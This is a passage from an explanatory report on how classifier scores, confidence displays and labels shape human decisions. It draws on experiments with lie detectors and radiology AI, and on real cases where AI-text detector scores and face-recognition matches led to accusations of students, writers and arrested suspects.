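| The diagnosis code for reflux | Risk of 0.1% | Deny |
| The two benign causes, rescaled to add up to 100% | Risk of 0.1% | Deny |
| The two benign causes, plus the fact that 30% belongs to unlisted causes with risks of 10% to 50% | Risk between 3.1% and 15.1% | Approve |
| A requirement that a serious cause be more likely than not | Probability of 30% | Deny |

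In the second row, the model's best guess is treated as the patient's condition. The fourth row shows that the insurer can do without the full list if it is told honestly how much is missing. Rescaling can also mislead in the other direction, because a request that lists only the serious causes would produce a risk of about 18%. The rule in the last row fails because it tests whether a serious cause is probable rather than whether the risk is high enough to justify a scan. Humpherys and Jones propose six safeguards for developers, regulators and insurers in response.

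Official American rules for medical records also turn some uncertain diagnoses into definite ones. If a doctor describes an inpatient's diagnosis as "probable", "suspected" or "likely" at discharge, CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) tell coders to "code the condition as if it existed". The stated reason is that the tests and initial treatment correspond most closely to those for the established diagnosis. That makes some sense for describing the care a hospital provided, but someone who later reads the code as a medical finding will not see the doctor's "probable". HIV is an exception because coders may record it only when it is confirmed.

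For outpatients, the rule is the opposite. Coders must leave out uncertain diagnoses and record what is known, such as a symptom. If the chest-pain patient goes home from the emergency department with "probable reflux", the record should show chest pain. If the hospital admits the same patient and later discharges them with the same wording, the record should show reflux. The symptom code avoids overstating certainty, but as Humpherys and Jones point out, no code can convey the 5.57% risk.

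Labels cause similar trouble when researchers use them as data. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that ignoring labeling errors can bias a later analysis even if more than 90% of the labels are correct. Suppose that AI-generated essays earn 10 points more than human-written ones, and that a university measures this gap with a detector that catches 90% of AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 1% of essays are AI-generated, almost 99% of the labels are correct. But about half the flagged essays have human authors, so the measured gap is less than 5 points. (This assumes that the detector's errors are unrelated to the grades.)

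### The case for labels

Many decisions are binary and leave little time for thought. Wynants and colleagues generally argue for continuous risks, but they accept that risk groups tied to recommended actions help in emergency medicine and other situations that need quick triage. A fixed threshold also lets other people check whether an institution followed its own rule. Even the coverage rule that Humpherys and Jones recommend ends with a threshold, which they want the insurer to set in advance so that others can audit the decision.

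Long lists of probabilities are also hard to read, as Sonntag and colleagues note about their skin cancer software, which distinguishes eight conditions. As a compromise, the software shows only the conditions with a probability above one in eight, and rescales each probability so that one in eight counts as zero confidence. This keeps a possible melanoma on the screen when a benign condition is more probable. But by their formula, a melanoma with a probability of 28% appears with a confidence of about 18%, so a reader who mistakes the confidence for a probability will underestimate the danger.

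The full list may be unnecessary for one fixed decision. If the only question is whether the chest-pain patient's risk exceeds 2%, the figure of 5.57% is enough. The list becomes useful when the outcome, the table of risks or the decision might change.

Wrong probabilities can also do harm. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Calibration* that poorly calibrated models can mislead doctors and worsen their decisions. A provider that has never tested its scores for calibration may do better to report a label and how often that label has been right.

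Even with correct probabilities, the full calculation can be worse than the label. Humpherys and Jones show that this happens when the risk within a class depends strongly on the individual patient. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chest-pain patient's records show that any serious cause would have to be mild, with a tenth of the usual risk. The probabilities of the five causes are the same as before, but the patient's true risk is about 0.6%. The full calculation still gives 5.57% because it uses the table's average risks, so the insurer would approve a scan that its own rule doesn't cover. The label's 0.1% is much closer to the true risk and leads to the right decision under that rule.

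## How people read scores in experiments

Researchers have studied how people use scores and labels by showing them advice from a classifier, sometimes an invented one, and recording whether they followed it. Two of the experiments described here asked people to judge whether a stranger was lying, which is similar to the instructor's task, though none of the experiments used AI-text detectors.

### Advice from a lie detector

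In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people each judged whether ten written accounts were true, and half of them were. The accounts described events that people sometimes lie about, such as a car accident or a missed deadline. Each account appeared beside a prediction from a lie detector that the researchers had invented. The researchers told some participants that the detector was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, and its predictions were correct at about those rates.

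Each prediction appeared as a point on a slider from −50 (a lie) to +50 (the truth). The distance from the middle showed the model's confidence, which had five levels. Participants gave their own judgment on an identical slider.

People's answers stayed closer to the more accurate model's predictions. When it predicted a lie, their answers were on average 17.0 points nearer to "truth" than the prediction, compared with 21.8 points for the 54% model. They resisted predictions of truth much less, by 2.7 and 7.8 points respectively. The gap between people's answers and the predictions grew with the model's confidence, especially when it predicted a lie, although the researchers had expected people to stay closer to the accurate model when it was confident.

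Part of this pattern comes from the slider. Suppose a participant ignores the model and always answers +15, because they tend to believe people. That answer is 20 points from a weak accusation at −5 and 60 points from a strong one at −45. It is 10 points from a weak prediction of truth at +5 and 30 points from a strong one at +45. The gap grows with the model's confidence, and grows most for accusations, even though this participant never reacts to the model. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people resist accusations than that they distrust confident predictions.

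Some of the resistance was also reasonable. The researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so a very confident prediction was no more likely to be right than an indecisive one. On average, the displayed confidence corresponded to a probability of about 75%, which is far too high for a model that is right 54% of the time. Someone who learned nothing from the accounts should have answered about −4 to each accusation by that model, which is about 21 points nearer to "truth" than the predictions were on average. The participants' answers were 21.8 points nearer on average.

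With the 89% model, the same person should have answered about −39, a stronger accusation than the model's average. Participants moved 17 points the other way and lost accuracy. The 89% model alone separated lies from truths with an AUROC of 0.90, while participants who saw its predictions reached only 0.76. Participants who saw the 54% model's predictions reached 0.57, not significantly better than the model's own 0.54.

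Participants who rated themselves better than the model at spotting lies tended to depart further from its predictions, though the correlation was modest (0.34) and they gave these ratings after the task. Loconte and colleagues also point to truth-default theory, the idea that people assume honesty unless something makes them suspicious, and to the social consequences of a false accusation. But participants earned nothing extra for accuracy and were not told what would happen to a writer they judged to be lying. The effect of confidence seemed to depend on both the model's accuracy and the type of prediction, but this was no longer significant once the researchers included 120 people they had originally excluded, mostly for failing attention checks.

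### People who ask for a prediction

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, used a real algorithm and real money. Each of 2,040 judges read one statement about a stranger's weekend plans and decided whether it was true. They earned £0.50 for a correct answer, and knew that half of all the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. The algorithm was right about 67% of the statements. It returned only a label, without a score.

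Judges without the algorithm accused the writer 19% of the time. In a second group, everyone saw the algorithm's prediction. They followed 87% of its predictions of truth but only 40% of its predictions of lying, which fits the reluctance in Loconte's experiment. In a third group, judges could buy the prediction for £0.05. Only 31% bought it, but 85% of these buyers accused the writer when the algorithm predicted a lie.

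The published rates imply these numbers of accusations per 100 statements:

| Who decided | Accusations | Correct | False | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges without the algorithm | 19.2 | 7.8 | 11.4 | 46% |
| Judges who all saw the prediction | 30.4 | 18.4 | 12.0 | 56% |
| Judges who could buy the prediction | 31.8 | 16.3 | 15.5 | 51% |
| The algorithm alone | 63.9 | 40.4 | 23.5 | 67% |

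When all judges saw the prediction, correct accusations more than doubled and false ones barely increased. When judges had to buy the prediction, false accusations rose by about a third, although chance could barely explain that increase. The algorithm alone was the most accurate, but it made about twice as many false accusations as judges working without it. Whether it outperformed them therefore depends on how bad a false accusation is compared with a missed lie.

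The buyers might have been readier to accuse people from the start. To check this, the researchers offered the prediction to a fourth group and then withheld it. Those who had asked for it accused the writer 28% of the time, and those who hadn't did so 21% of the time. The difference was not significant, but the group was too small to rule out a modest one.

von Schenk and colleagues suggest that when everyone saw the prediction, the people who would not have asked for it simply ignored it. The numbers fit. If 31% of judges follow a prediction of lying 85% of the time, and the rest accuse about 20% of the time whatever it is, the overall rate is 40%, as in the second group. On this reading, asking for the prediction may not change how people use it. It may only reveal who was already inclined to rely on an algorithm. The price may matter too, since a free prediction could attract people who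 are merely curious and less committed to following it.

### Automation bias in medical imaging

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. The best-known recent evidence comes from breast imaging. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists put in the correct category:

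| Radiologists | Number | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the wrong suggestion was too high (a false alarm in this setting), the inexperienced radiologists followed it more than either other group did.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* says the study has strong internal validity but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The table compares correct advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have performed without advice.

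In a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 readings both with and without the marks.

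A score can change what people do more than it changes what they report. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* showed radiology residents wrong risk estimates in simulated breast imaging cases. Their BI-RADS accuracy did not fall significantly, but their choices about patient care got worse. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. Similarly, an instructor might sincerely say that a detector's score proves nothing and then grade the essay more harshly.

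The experiments don't explain why radiologists followed wrong advice so often while most people judging whether someone had lied rejected accusations. Accusing someone of lying carries a social risk that choosing a BI-RADS category doesn't, and people may trust their own judgment of honesty more than their reading of an image. But the studies differ in their participants, their tasks and the form of the advice, and none of them tested whether the same people treat a diagnosis and an accusation differently.

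### Percentages, frequencies and risk categories

Two wordings of the same number can lead to different decisions. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, sent questionnaires to 1,487 members of a professional association for psychiatry and law, and 409 replied. The respondents read case summaries of patients hospitalized with mental disorders, estimated how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge, and rated the risk as high, medium or low.

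Clinicians gave lower probabilities for the patients simply because the answer scale allowed finer distinctions among small probabilities. Instruction in making such judgments did not remove the effect.

The researchers also compared probabilities with frequencies. Clinicians gave lower estimates on average when they answered in frequencies. But they considered a patient more dangerous at a given frequency than at the equivalent probability, whether they or someone else had supplied the number. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up survey of 226 clinical psychologists, found that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in the hospital if they read that "20 out of 100 patients" like this one would be violent than if they read "20% likely". Slovic and colleagues thought that frequencies evoke more frightening images because "20 out of 100" makes people picture 20 violent patients.

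The two wordings also differ in that "20 out of 100 patients" names a group and "20% likely" does not. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for developers of patient decision aids, treats this as a separate issue. It accepts both "10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes" and "10% of those with pre-diabetes", as long as the sentence also gives the period, but objects to "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which leaves out the reference class. Writers can therefore use a percentage and still name the reference class, without asking readers to picture individual people.

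This affects the wording of face-value reports. "Of 100 essays with similar scores, 78 were AI-generated" makes the reference class clear, but it may also make an instructor picture 78 cheating students. Adding that students wrote the other 22 might offset this. We can't tell from these violence studies whether it would, because they concerned small risks of a frightening event.

Some researchers combine formats. The final survey in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* used percentages throughout and translated the figure into a frequency once, because people perceive the two differently. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a summary of research on jurors, advises expert witnesses to present violence risk in several formats, together with a plan for managing it, so that jurors don't overestimate the danger.

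Words such as "unlikely" or "possible" can replace numbers, but people interpret them so differently that *Development and Usability of ADappt*, which describes a tool for communicating dementia risk, advises against relying on them. Risk bands such as low, medium and high are practical, but like other labels they hide differences in risk, and *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* warns that they can also make predictions less well calibrated.

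Many people find error rates confusing, and charts can help. In *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman compared bar charts with two displays common among experts: ROC curves, which plot the detection rate against the false positive rate, and confusion matrices, which are tables of correct and wrong labels. Users mainly struggled to tell the true class from the predicted one, so they mixed up false positives and false negatives. Technical terms and the symmetry of the tables made this worse. The bar charts reduced the confusion by showing plain counts and using color and position to separate the classes. For the invented test of 2,000 essays, such a chart would show the 160 human-written essays labeled "AI-generated" as a separate block.

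Researchers in this area have studied ranges less. For the 78% rate in the invented test, the 95% interval is about 72% to 83%. Reporting that range would show the instructor how precisely the test measured the rate. But an instructor might mistake a narrow range for near-certainty about the student.

### Displays of confidence

Many products display a confidence figure without explaining what it means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups of such displays. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was correct, a misreading like that of some early Botometer users. Others thought it reflected agreement with or among the sources. One assumed that a system showing very high confidence had already checked its answer and that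 checking it again was unnecessary. Several people switched between interpretations during the same interview.

Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but the readings have different consequences. An instructor who takes "high confidence" to mean that a check has already taken place has little reason to make one, and might never ask the student for drafts.

The same researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each saw one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics calculation or a drug dose. Some answers came with a confidence label or a percentage (85% or 30%), and others with sources or with nothing. Across the displays that expressed confidence, people rated high-confidence answers only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 versus 3.62 out of 5), and both ratings were above the midpoint.

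Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed exact, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust, slightly below confidence labels. The higher trust doesn't make labels better, because trust is useful only if the answer is reliable. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer made a significant difference to their trust, but those who had seen high confidence lost more trust on average than those who had seen low confidence.

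A better score can improve people's judgments even if its name is vague. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether an AI model had correctly answered a question about a picture the participants could not see. Everyone read the model's explanation, and some also saw a score for the explanation's quality. On one set of questions, the best score raised the share of correct judgments by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the rate at which people believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Calling the same number "AI confidence" instead of naming the quality it measured made little difference. Replacing numbers with descriptions helped for one kind of score and hurt for another.

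He and colleagues also showed people four kinds of score under the same name. People judged more accurately when the scores were better calibrated. Calibration error explained about 60% of the variation in their accuracy, though that percentage is very uncertain because there were only four kinds of score. The result still suggests that a provider should test its scores before working on how to present them.

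People can learn what a display means if they can check the results. In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, Meyers, Murry and colleagues gave 130 people 15 seconds at a time to correct a classifier's labels on 15 pictures of cats and dogs. A green border meant confidence of at least 80%, and a yellow one meant less. In their written comments, participants with a calibrated model reported that it was accurate when confident far more often than participants whose model was confident whether or not it was right. Participants could see whether a picture showed a cat, but an instructor who reads a flagged essay usually gets no such feedback.

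Even with feedback, people judge a classifier's accuracy partly by which mistakes it makes. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) tested 225 people, some of whom used one of three invented classifiers, each 73% accurate. People estimated lower accuracy when the mistakes were on easy cases than when they were on cases that humans also find hard. Similarly, one absurd flag may affect an instructor's impression of a detector more than the detector's false positive rate does.

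### When departing from a score is reasonable

Jessica Hullman explains on a Columbia University statistics blog why people may have good reasons to disagree with even a calibrated prediction. If the prediction is all they know, they can't do better than treat it as the true probability. But institutions often want a human to decide because that person may have information that wasn't available to the model.

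Suppose the 78% rate fits the student's course, so the odds that the essay is AI-generated are 78 to 22. The student then shows the instructor a detailed draft history. Suppose such histories are ten times as common for essays that students wrote themselves as for AI-generated ones, whatever the detector's score. An instructor who applies Bayes' rule correctly would divide the odds by ten, which gives 7.8 to 22, or a probability of 26%. An experiment that measured only how far the instructor's estimate was from the detector's 78% would record this as a deviation of 52 points.

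New evidence should change the estimate only if the score doesn't already reflect it. An instructor who raises the estimate to 90% because the essay sounds unusually smooth may be counting the same evidence twice, since the detector has probably already responded to that smoothness.

People in the lie detection experiments had little to add, because they saw only the same text as the algorithm and most people are barely better than chance at spotting lies. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model was 69% accurate alone, but accuracy fell to chance when participants could overrule or adjust its predictions. They also cite a meta-analysis in which combining people and AI tended to help on tasks where people alone did better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI alone did better. An instructor who knows the student and can ask questions is in a better position than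 these participants were, but only if they use that information.

People can also believe a prediction and still reasonably refuse to act on it. About 63% of the accusations by von Schenk's algorithm were correct. By the threshold formula, a judge who considers a false accusation more than 1.7 times as bad as a missed lie should not accuse anyone based on the algorithm's prediction alone. Of the people who saw a prediction of lying, 60% did not accuse the writer, and some of them may have reasoned this way. Comparing how often people follow advice with how often it is correct therefore can't show whether they decided well.

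Hullman adds that professionals such as doctors may have to defend a single decision by showing that nobody could have made a better one with the information available. Calibration can't establish this, and some algorithms achieve calibration by adding random noise to individual predictions.

### From experiments to real accusations

An instructor who pastes an essay into a detector has asked for a prediction, like the people who bought one from von Schenk's team. An instructor whose submission system displays a score automatically is more like the judges who were all shown one. If the difference carries over to instructors, fewer would use a voluntary detector, but those who did would be much readier to act on a flag. The buyers' 85% rate is too uncertain to use as a forecast because it comes from 106 people, each of whom judged one stranger.

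Both lie detection experiments also used equal numbers of true and false statements. If 10% of the statements had been lies, and the algorithm had kept the same error rates, only 16% of its accusations would have been correct. Judges who followed 85% of those accusations would have accused mostly honest people. The experiments can't show whether people would become more cautious if lies were rarer, because neither varied the proportion of lies.

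The consequences were also small. In von Schenk's experiment, judges took about four minutes, and a false accusation cost the writer a bonus of at most £2. A misconduct case can damage a student's education, which should make an instructor more careful. But the instructor may also feel pressure not to ignore a flag, and neither experiment included anything comparable.

Accountability could make people rely on a score less or more. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests that people rely less on automation if they feel responsible for their own decisions. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that an algorithm may let accusers shift responsibility onto it, though the judges in their experiment never had to face the people they accused. An instructor who has to explain a decision at a hearing might look for better evidence, or might cite the detector's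 score as the explanation.

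## How scores were used as proof in universities, publishing and policing

A person accused in a real dispute can lose a grade, a job or months of freedom. Court and ombudsman records for some of these disputes show who saw the score, what else they knew and what they did next.

### A 100% score at Adelphi University

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in a history essay. Newby is autistic, and a tutor from the university's support program had helped him with it. According to Judge Marber (2026) in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, his professor, Micah Oelze, gave the essay a zero, met him three days later, and reported him that same day for using generative AI. Oelze cited a Turnitin AI score of 100% and concluded that the essay had "been produced by artificial intelligence".

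Turnitin's percentage is a share of the text, not a level of certainty. It also wasn't Oelze's only reason. He wrote that the essay lacked "the voice that I associate with Orion", according to the newspaper Newsday.

Newby denied using AI. Oelze reported that Newby had admitted to using Grammarly, a writing assistant with generative features, but Newby said he had mentioned only a tutor's help with grammar. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and Newby said both gave a 0% chance that AI had written it.

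Almost two weeks after the report, the university's academic integrity officer wrote to Newby that "Oelze has found you responsible" and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. Oelze, the professor, thought he had only made an allegation. He told Newby by email the next day that he had expected the officer's team to look at the file and make its own decision. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later, writing that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence and reasoning sufficient.

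The workshop was a mild sanction, but a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion. Newsday reported that the family spent a six-figure sum on legal costs. In January 2026 Marber annulled the finding as "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. She thought Oelze's email had undermined his own accusation. She also objected that Newby had no chance to consult an adviser, and that the officer had ignored the other detectors' results and ruled on an appeal against his own decision.

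Marber did not decide whether Turnitin is reliable or who wrote the essay, but CBS News reported in *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* that a court had found that Newby did not use AI to cheat. The two favorable detector results don't show who wrote the essay either, because his parents chose the detectors and a 0% result means little if a detector often misses AI text.

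### Conversations that became evidence

Turnitin warns on its website that its results should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student", as the ABA Journal reports in *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. The company's vice-president of AI told Times Higher Education that detection should be "a kick-off to a conversation".

Universities give their staff similar warnings, with mixed results. The University of Melbourne tells staff in *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* that a high score is not proof of misconduct. But the student union's advocacy service told the student magazine Farrago that many allegations in the months after the tool's 2023 launch had rested on the score alone. The service also said that staff training and new policies in 2025 had improved matters. The University at Buffalo says that its instructors must have evidence beyond the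 detector. Yet the ABA Journal reports that the university accused a student of cheating on three assignments because of Turnitin's results, and that she then had to show she had not cheated.

A conversation can also create new problems. In July 2025 the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, published six case summaries about AI. One of them, OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), concerns an international student whose assignment Turnitin had flagged as largely AI-generated. The university held a viva, an oral examination, and later found the student guilty of misconduct. It said the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed that the student had described using Google to find synonyms. The university had also not asked for notes and drafts, although its procedures required this. The OIA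 asked the university to reconsider, but thought a separate finding of collusion was reasonable. A transcript might also have settled the disagreement between Newby and Oelze about Grammarly.

A viva's timing also matters. *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (Times Higher Education, 2025) describes another of the six cases, in which the OIA found that a university had relied too heavily on a viva. The student had complained that it took place some time after submission, when anyone might have forgotten details of their own essay.

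At Yale, an inquiry into whether a student had used AI led to a separate offense. GPTZero flagged a final exam by Thierry Rignol, an executive MBA student, according to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), a page by a company that sells essay feedback. eDiscovery Today's *Yale AI-Cheating Dispute* (2026) reports that members of the honor committee asked Rignol for the original file after his hearing, and he sent it an hour later. They then asked him to come back to have his laptop examined, and he asked whether the following week would work. That evening the committee found him liable for "not being forthcoming", without ruling on whether he had used AI, and Yale suspended him for a year. The committee later decided that he had broken the exam's rules and gave him an F. Rignol sued, and in May 2025 the court denied him a preliminary injunction.

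The committee may have had good reasons to doubt his answers. But the score that started the inquiry was not a formal ground for the suspension, so a rule against punishing students because of a score alone would not have prevented it.

### Findings that relied on other evidence

The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, after accusing him of using AI on an August 2024 exam that banned it. Yang denies using AI. The evidence at his hearing included an AI-probability score, but *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the panel did not rely on detector results. The panel relied on the graders' judgment that AI had written the answers, and on irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony. Yang had months of notice and could question witnesses. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the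 expulsion in February 2026.

That court asked whether substantial evidence supported the panel's finding, which is a lower bar than showing that Yang used AI. Graders who try to recognize AI writing by eye also make errors, usually at unknown rates. One faculty member ran the exam questions through an AI program and found the output comparable to Yang's answers. Interpreting that similarity requires knowing how closely such output resembles the answers of students who worked without AI.

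In a pending lawsuit against the University of Michigan, a student challenges a similar comparison. According to GradPilot, she alleges that the instructor prompted an AI system with her outline and treated the output's resemblance to her essay as proof. Text generated from a student's outline is bound to resemble the student's essay. The complaint names no detector, so avoiding scores does not by itself make an accusation sounder.

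Three more of the OIA's cases show how much the other evidence can vary:

- A university gave an autistic student a zero after comparing the essay with the student's earlier work, some of which the student never got to see. The detector had flagged this student once before, and the university had accepted then that the student had not used AI. After the OIA upheld the complaint, the university reconsidered and found no misconduct.
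- A postgraduate's essay had a high Turnitin score and contained references to works that did not exist. Fake references are stronger evidence than a score because anyone can check them. But the student blamed careless record-keeping and supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts, and the OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why it rejected this. The university agreed to start again.
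- A student admitted in a viva to having used AI in a dissertation without declaring it. The university gave a zero, and the OIA found that reasonable. Its summary mentions no detector.

In another OIA case, an MBA student cited a detector score to support a complaint that a university's feedback on a dissertation was partly AI-generated. The OIA thought it reasonable for the university to give more weight to the marker's account of how the marking was done. Students accused because of a detector score could ask for their own accounts of how they did the work to be treated the same way. The OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university and tells it to weigh detector results against other evidence.

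### How high a score makes teachers act

Barlow, in *What AI Range Is Acceptable?*, reports a survey by GPTZero, which sells a detector. The company asked more than a hundred educators among its contacts what score would make them investigate a student's work further:

| AI score | Would start in this range | Would start in this range or a lower one |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| 21–40% | 31.6% | 47.8% |
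| 41–60% | 23.1% | 70.9% |
| 61–80% | 15.4% | 86.3% |
| 81–100% | 9.4% | 95.7% |

The remaining 4.3% chose none of these ranges. Nearly half would start at a score of 40% or less, and about a quarter would wait for a score above 60%. An essay that scored 30% could therefore lead one instructor to ask questions and another to say nothing. Starting at a low score is defensible if the next step is only a conversation.

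Some of the educators Barlow quotes go further. One grader would make a student rewrite an essay that scored 53%, "because it's more than 50% AI generated". That treats the score as a share of the text, which Barlow warns against in the same article. A writing professor has students run each other's drafts through GPTZero and report any classmate whose draft scores above 50%. Another evaluator finds a score of 100% less convincing than a somewhat lower one because, in this person's view, nobody would submit a paper copied entirely from ChatGPT.

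The respondents came from GPTZero's community and described what they would do, so the survey doesn't show how teachers in general behave. It also had no question about what score would lead them to impose a penalty.

### Pangram and the accusations in publishing

An editor can turn down a writer without giving reasons, which makes the influence of a score hard to trace. NPR interviewed the ghostwriter Sally McGraw for *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). A prospective client had told her that several detectors flagged her writing sample. McGraw says she wrote all of it herself, and believes she lost the job of writing the full book proposal because of the flags. The client told NPR that she had screened the sample but chose another writer for experience and fit. McGraw was paid for her samples and decided not to press the matter.

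In late 2022 a detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage from a book by the science blogger Janelle Shane. She could prove otherwise because the book had come out in 2019. The computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explained to NPR that the passage may have been in the training data of the detector's language model, which would make it look unusually predictable. An unpublished sample like McGraw's would not have this problem, but its author would have no publication date to offer as proof.

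In 2026 scores began to reach the public directly, when the newsletter platform Substack made a deal with Pangram that lets readers scan posts for AI writing. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) quotes Substack's cofounder Chris Best, who argues that doubts about whether writing is real undermine trust in authorship and threaten writers' livelihoods. One critic called the arrangement "guilty until proven human". Readers can share the result of a scan without first asking the writer about it, and no committee reviews it.

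Some of the exposed writers probably did use AI. *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Semafor, 2026) reports that people have credited Pangram with helping to end a lucrative book deal and with exposing AI use at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, but it names no author. According to CJR, journalists writing for several publications, including The New York Times and Fortune, have admitted in the past year to using generative AI. CJR doesn't say whether a flag prompted any of these admissions, so they can't be counted as confirmed flags.

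Tests on texts of known origin provide better evidence. NPR cites a June 2026 study of four detectors, in which Pangram correctly identified AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and AI writing, and in 37 of 40 AI-written papers that a person had reworked. Given these results and Pangram's very low false positive rates in other tests, a long published article that it flags probably contains AI text. The flag is weaker evidence of how much of the article AI wrote, and it doesn't show whether the writer broke a publication's rules.

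CJR also describes the University of Maryland's newspaper study, which ran Pangram on 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and found AI text in more than 9% of them. If the false positive rate was 0.1%, at most about 1% of those flags were false, and removing them would hardly change the overall result. But Pangram could still have wrongly flagged as many as 186 articles, and someone might accuse their writers of using AI. The scores can therefore support a claim about newspapers in general while leaving some doubt about any one flagged article.

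Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, doesn't use detectors to screen submissions, but he thinks overwhelmed editors could use some of them if they check the results. He told NPR that flagged submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". This protects a writer's reputation but not their income, because an editor who rejects a manuscript over a false flag has still acted on a conclusion about its author. The Authors Guild wrote in May that detectors create an atmosphere "reminiscent of witch hunts", but it also acknowledged that readers lose trust when AI-generated work gets through undetected.

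### From a face match to an arrest

A face-recognition search compares a photo, such as a still from a surveillance video, with a database of known faces and ranks the people in it by similarity. Unless the system requires a minimum similarity, somebody always ranks first, even if the culprit isn't in the database. The top result is therefore a *candidate*, a person worth checking, and police departments commonly say so in their rules.

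When Detroit's police department officially adopted face recognition in 2019, it promised that a match would be only an investigative lead and never the sole basis for an arrest (Michigan Public, 2023). By August 2023, three of the known wrongful arrests after a face match had happened in Detroit. In one, police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after a poor source photo led to an incorrect match. Williams sued the police (Robertson, *Detroit man sues police for wrongfully arresting him based on facial recognition*, The Verge, 2021).

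In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking. She spent about ten hours in jail, and the authorities cleared her a month later. The department defended its facial recognition software and blamed the way a detective had handled a photo lineup after the match, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. A judge dismissed her lawsuit, Michigan Public reported in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025).

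The department had a point, because the lineup turned a candidate into an identified suspect. But a lineup is much less reliable when the candidate comes from a face search. The ACLU of Georgia explains in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that the software picks someone who looks like the culprit, while the other photos show people who resemble the culprit less. The ACLU attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to such lineups.

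Suppose, with invented figures, that a witness picks the culprit out of a lineup 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time. A pick then has a likelihood ratio of 12. If face search software chose the suspect for resembling the culprit, the witness is largely repeating the software's comparison and might pick an innocent suspect 40% of the time, which lowers the ratio to 1.5. Starting from even odds, an ordinary pick raises the probability of guilt to 92%, but a pick after a face search raises it to only 60%.

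In the spring of 2025, a woman with a fake US Army ID withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. Detectives ran surveillance footage through face-recognition software, which returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, as a potential match. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Facial Recognition Error Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Months*, they then decided that her facial features, body type and hairstyle resembled those of the woman in the footage. As far as published accounts show, they did not hold a lineup before the warrant was issued. In July, US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting.

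Lipps spent nearly six months in jail, almost four of them in Tennessee awaiting extradition. *Facial recognition is jailing the wrong people, police keep using it anyway* (Tom's Hardware) reports that she had never been to North Dakota and that bank records placed her more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the fraud. *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* (Biometric Update) sardonically describes the police as treating the error as regrettable but inevitable, and as leaving open another arrest if more evidence turned up. Her lawyers were considering a civil suit.

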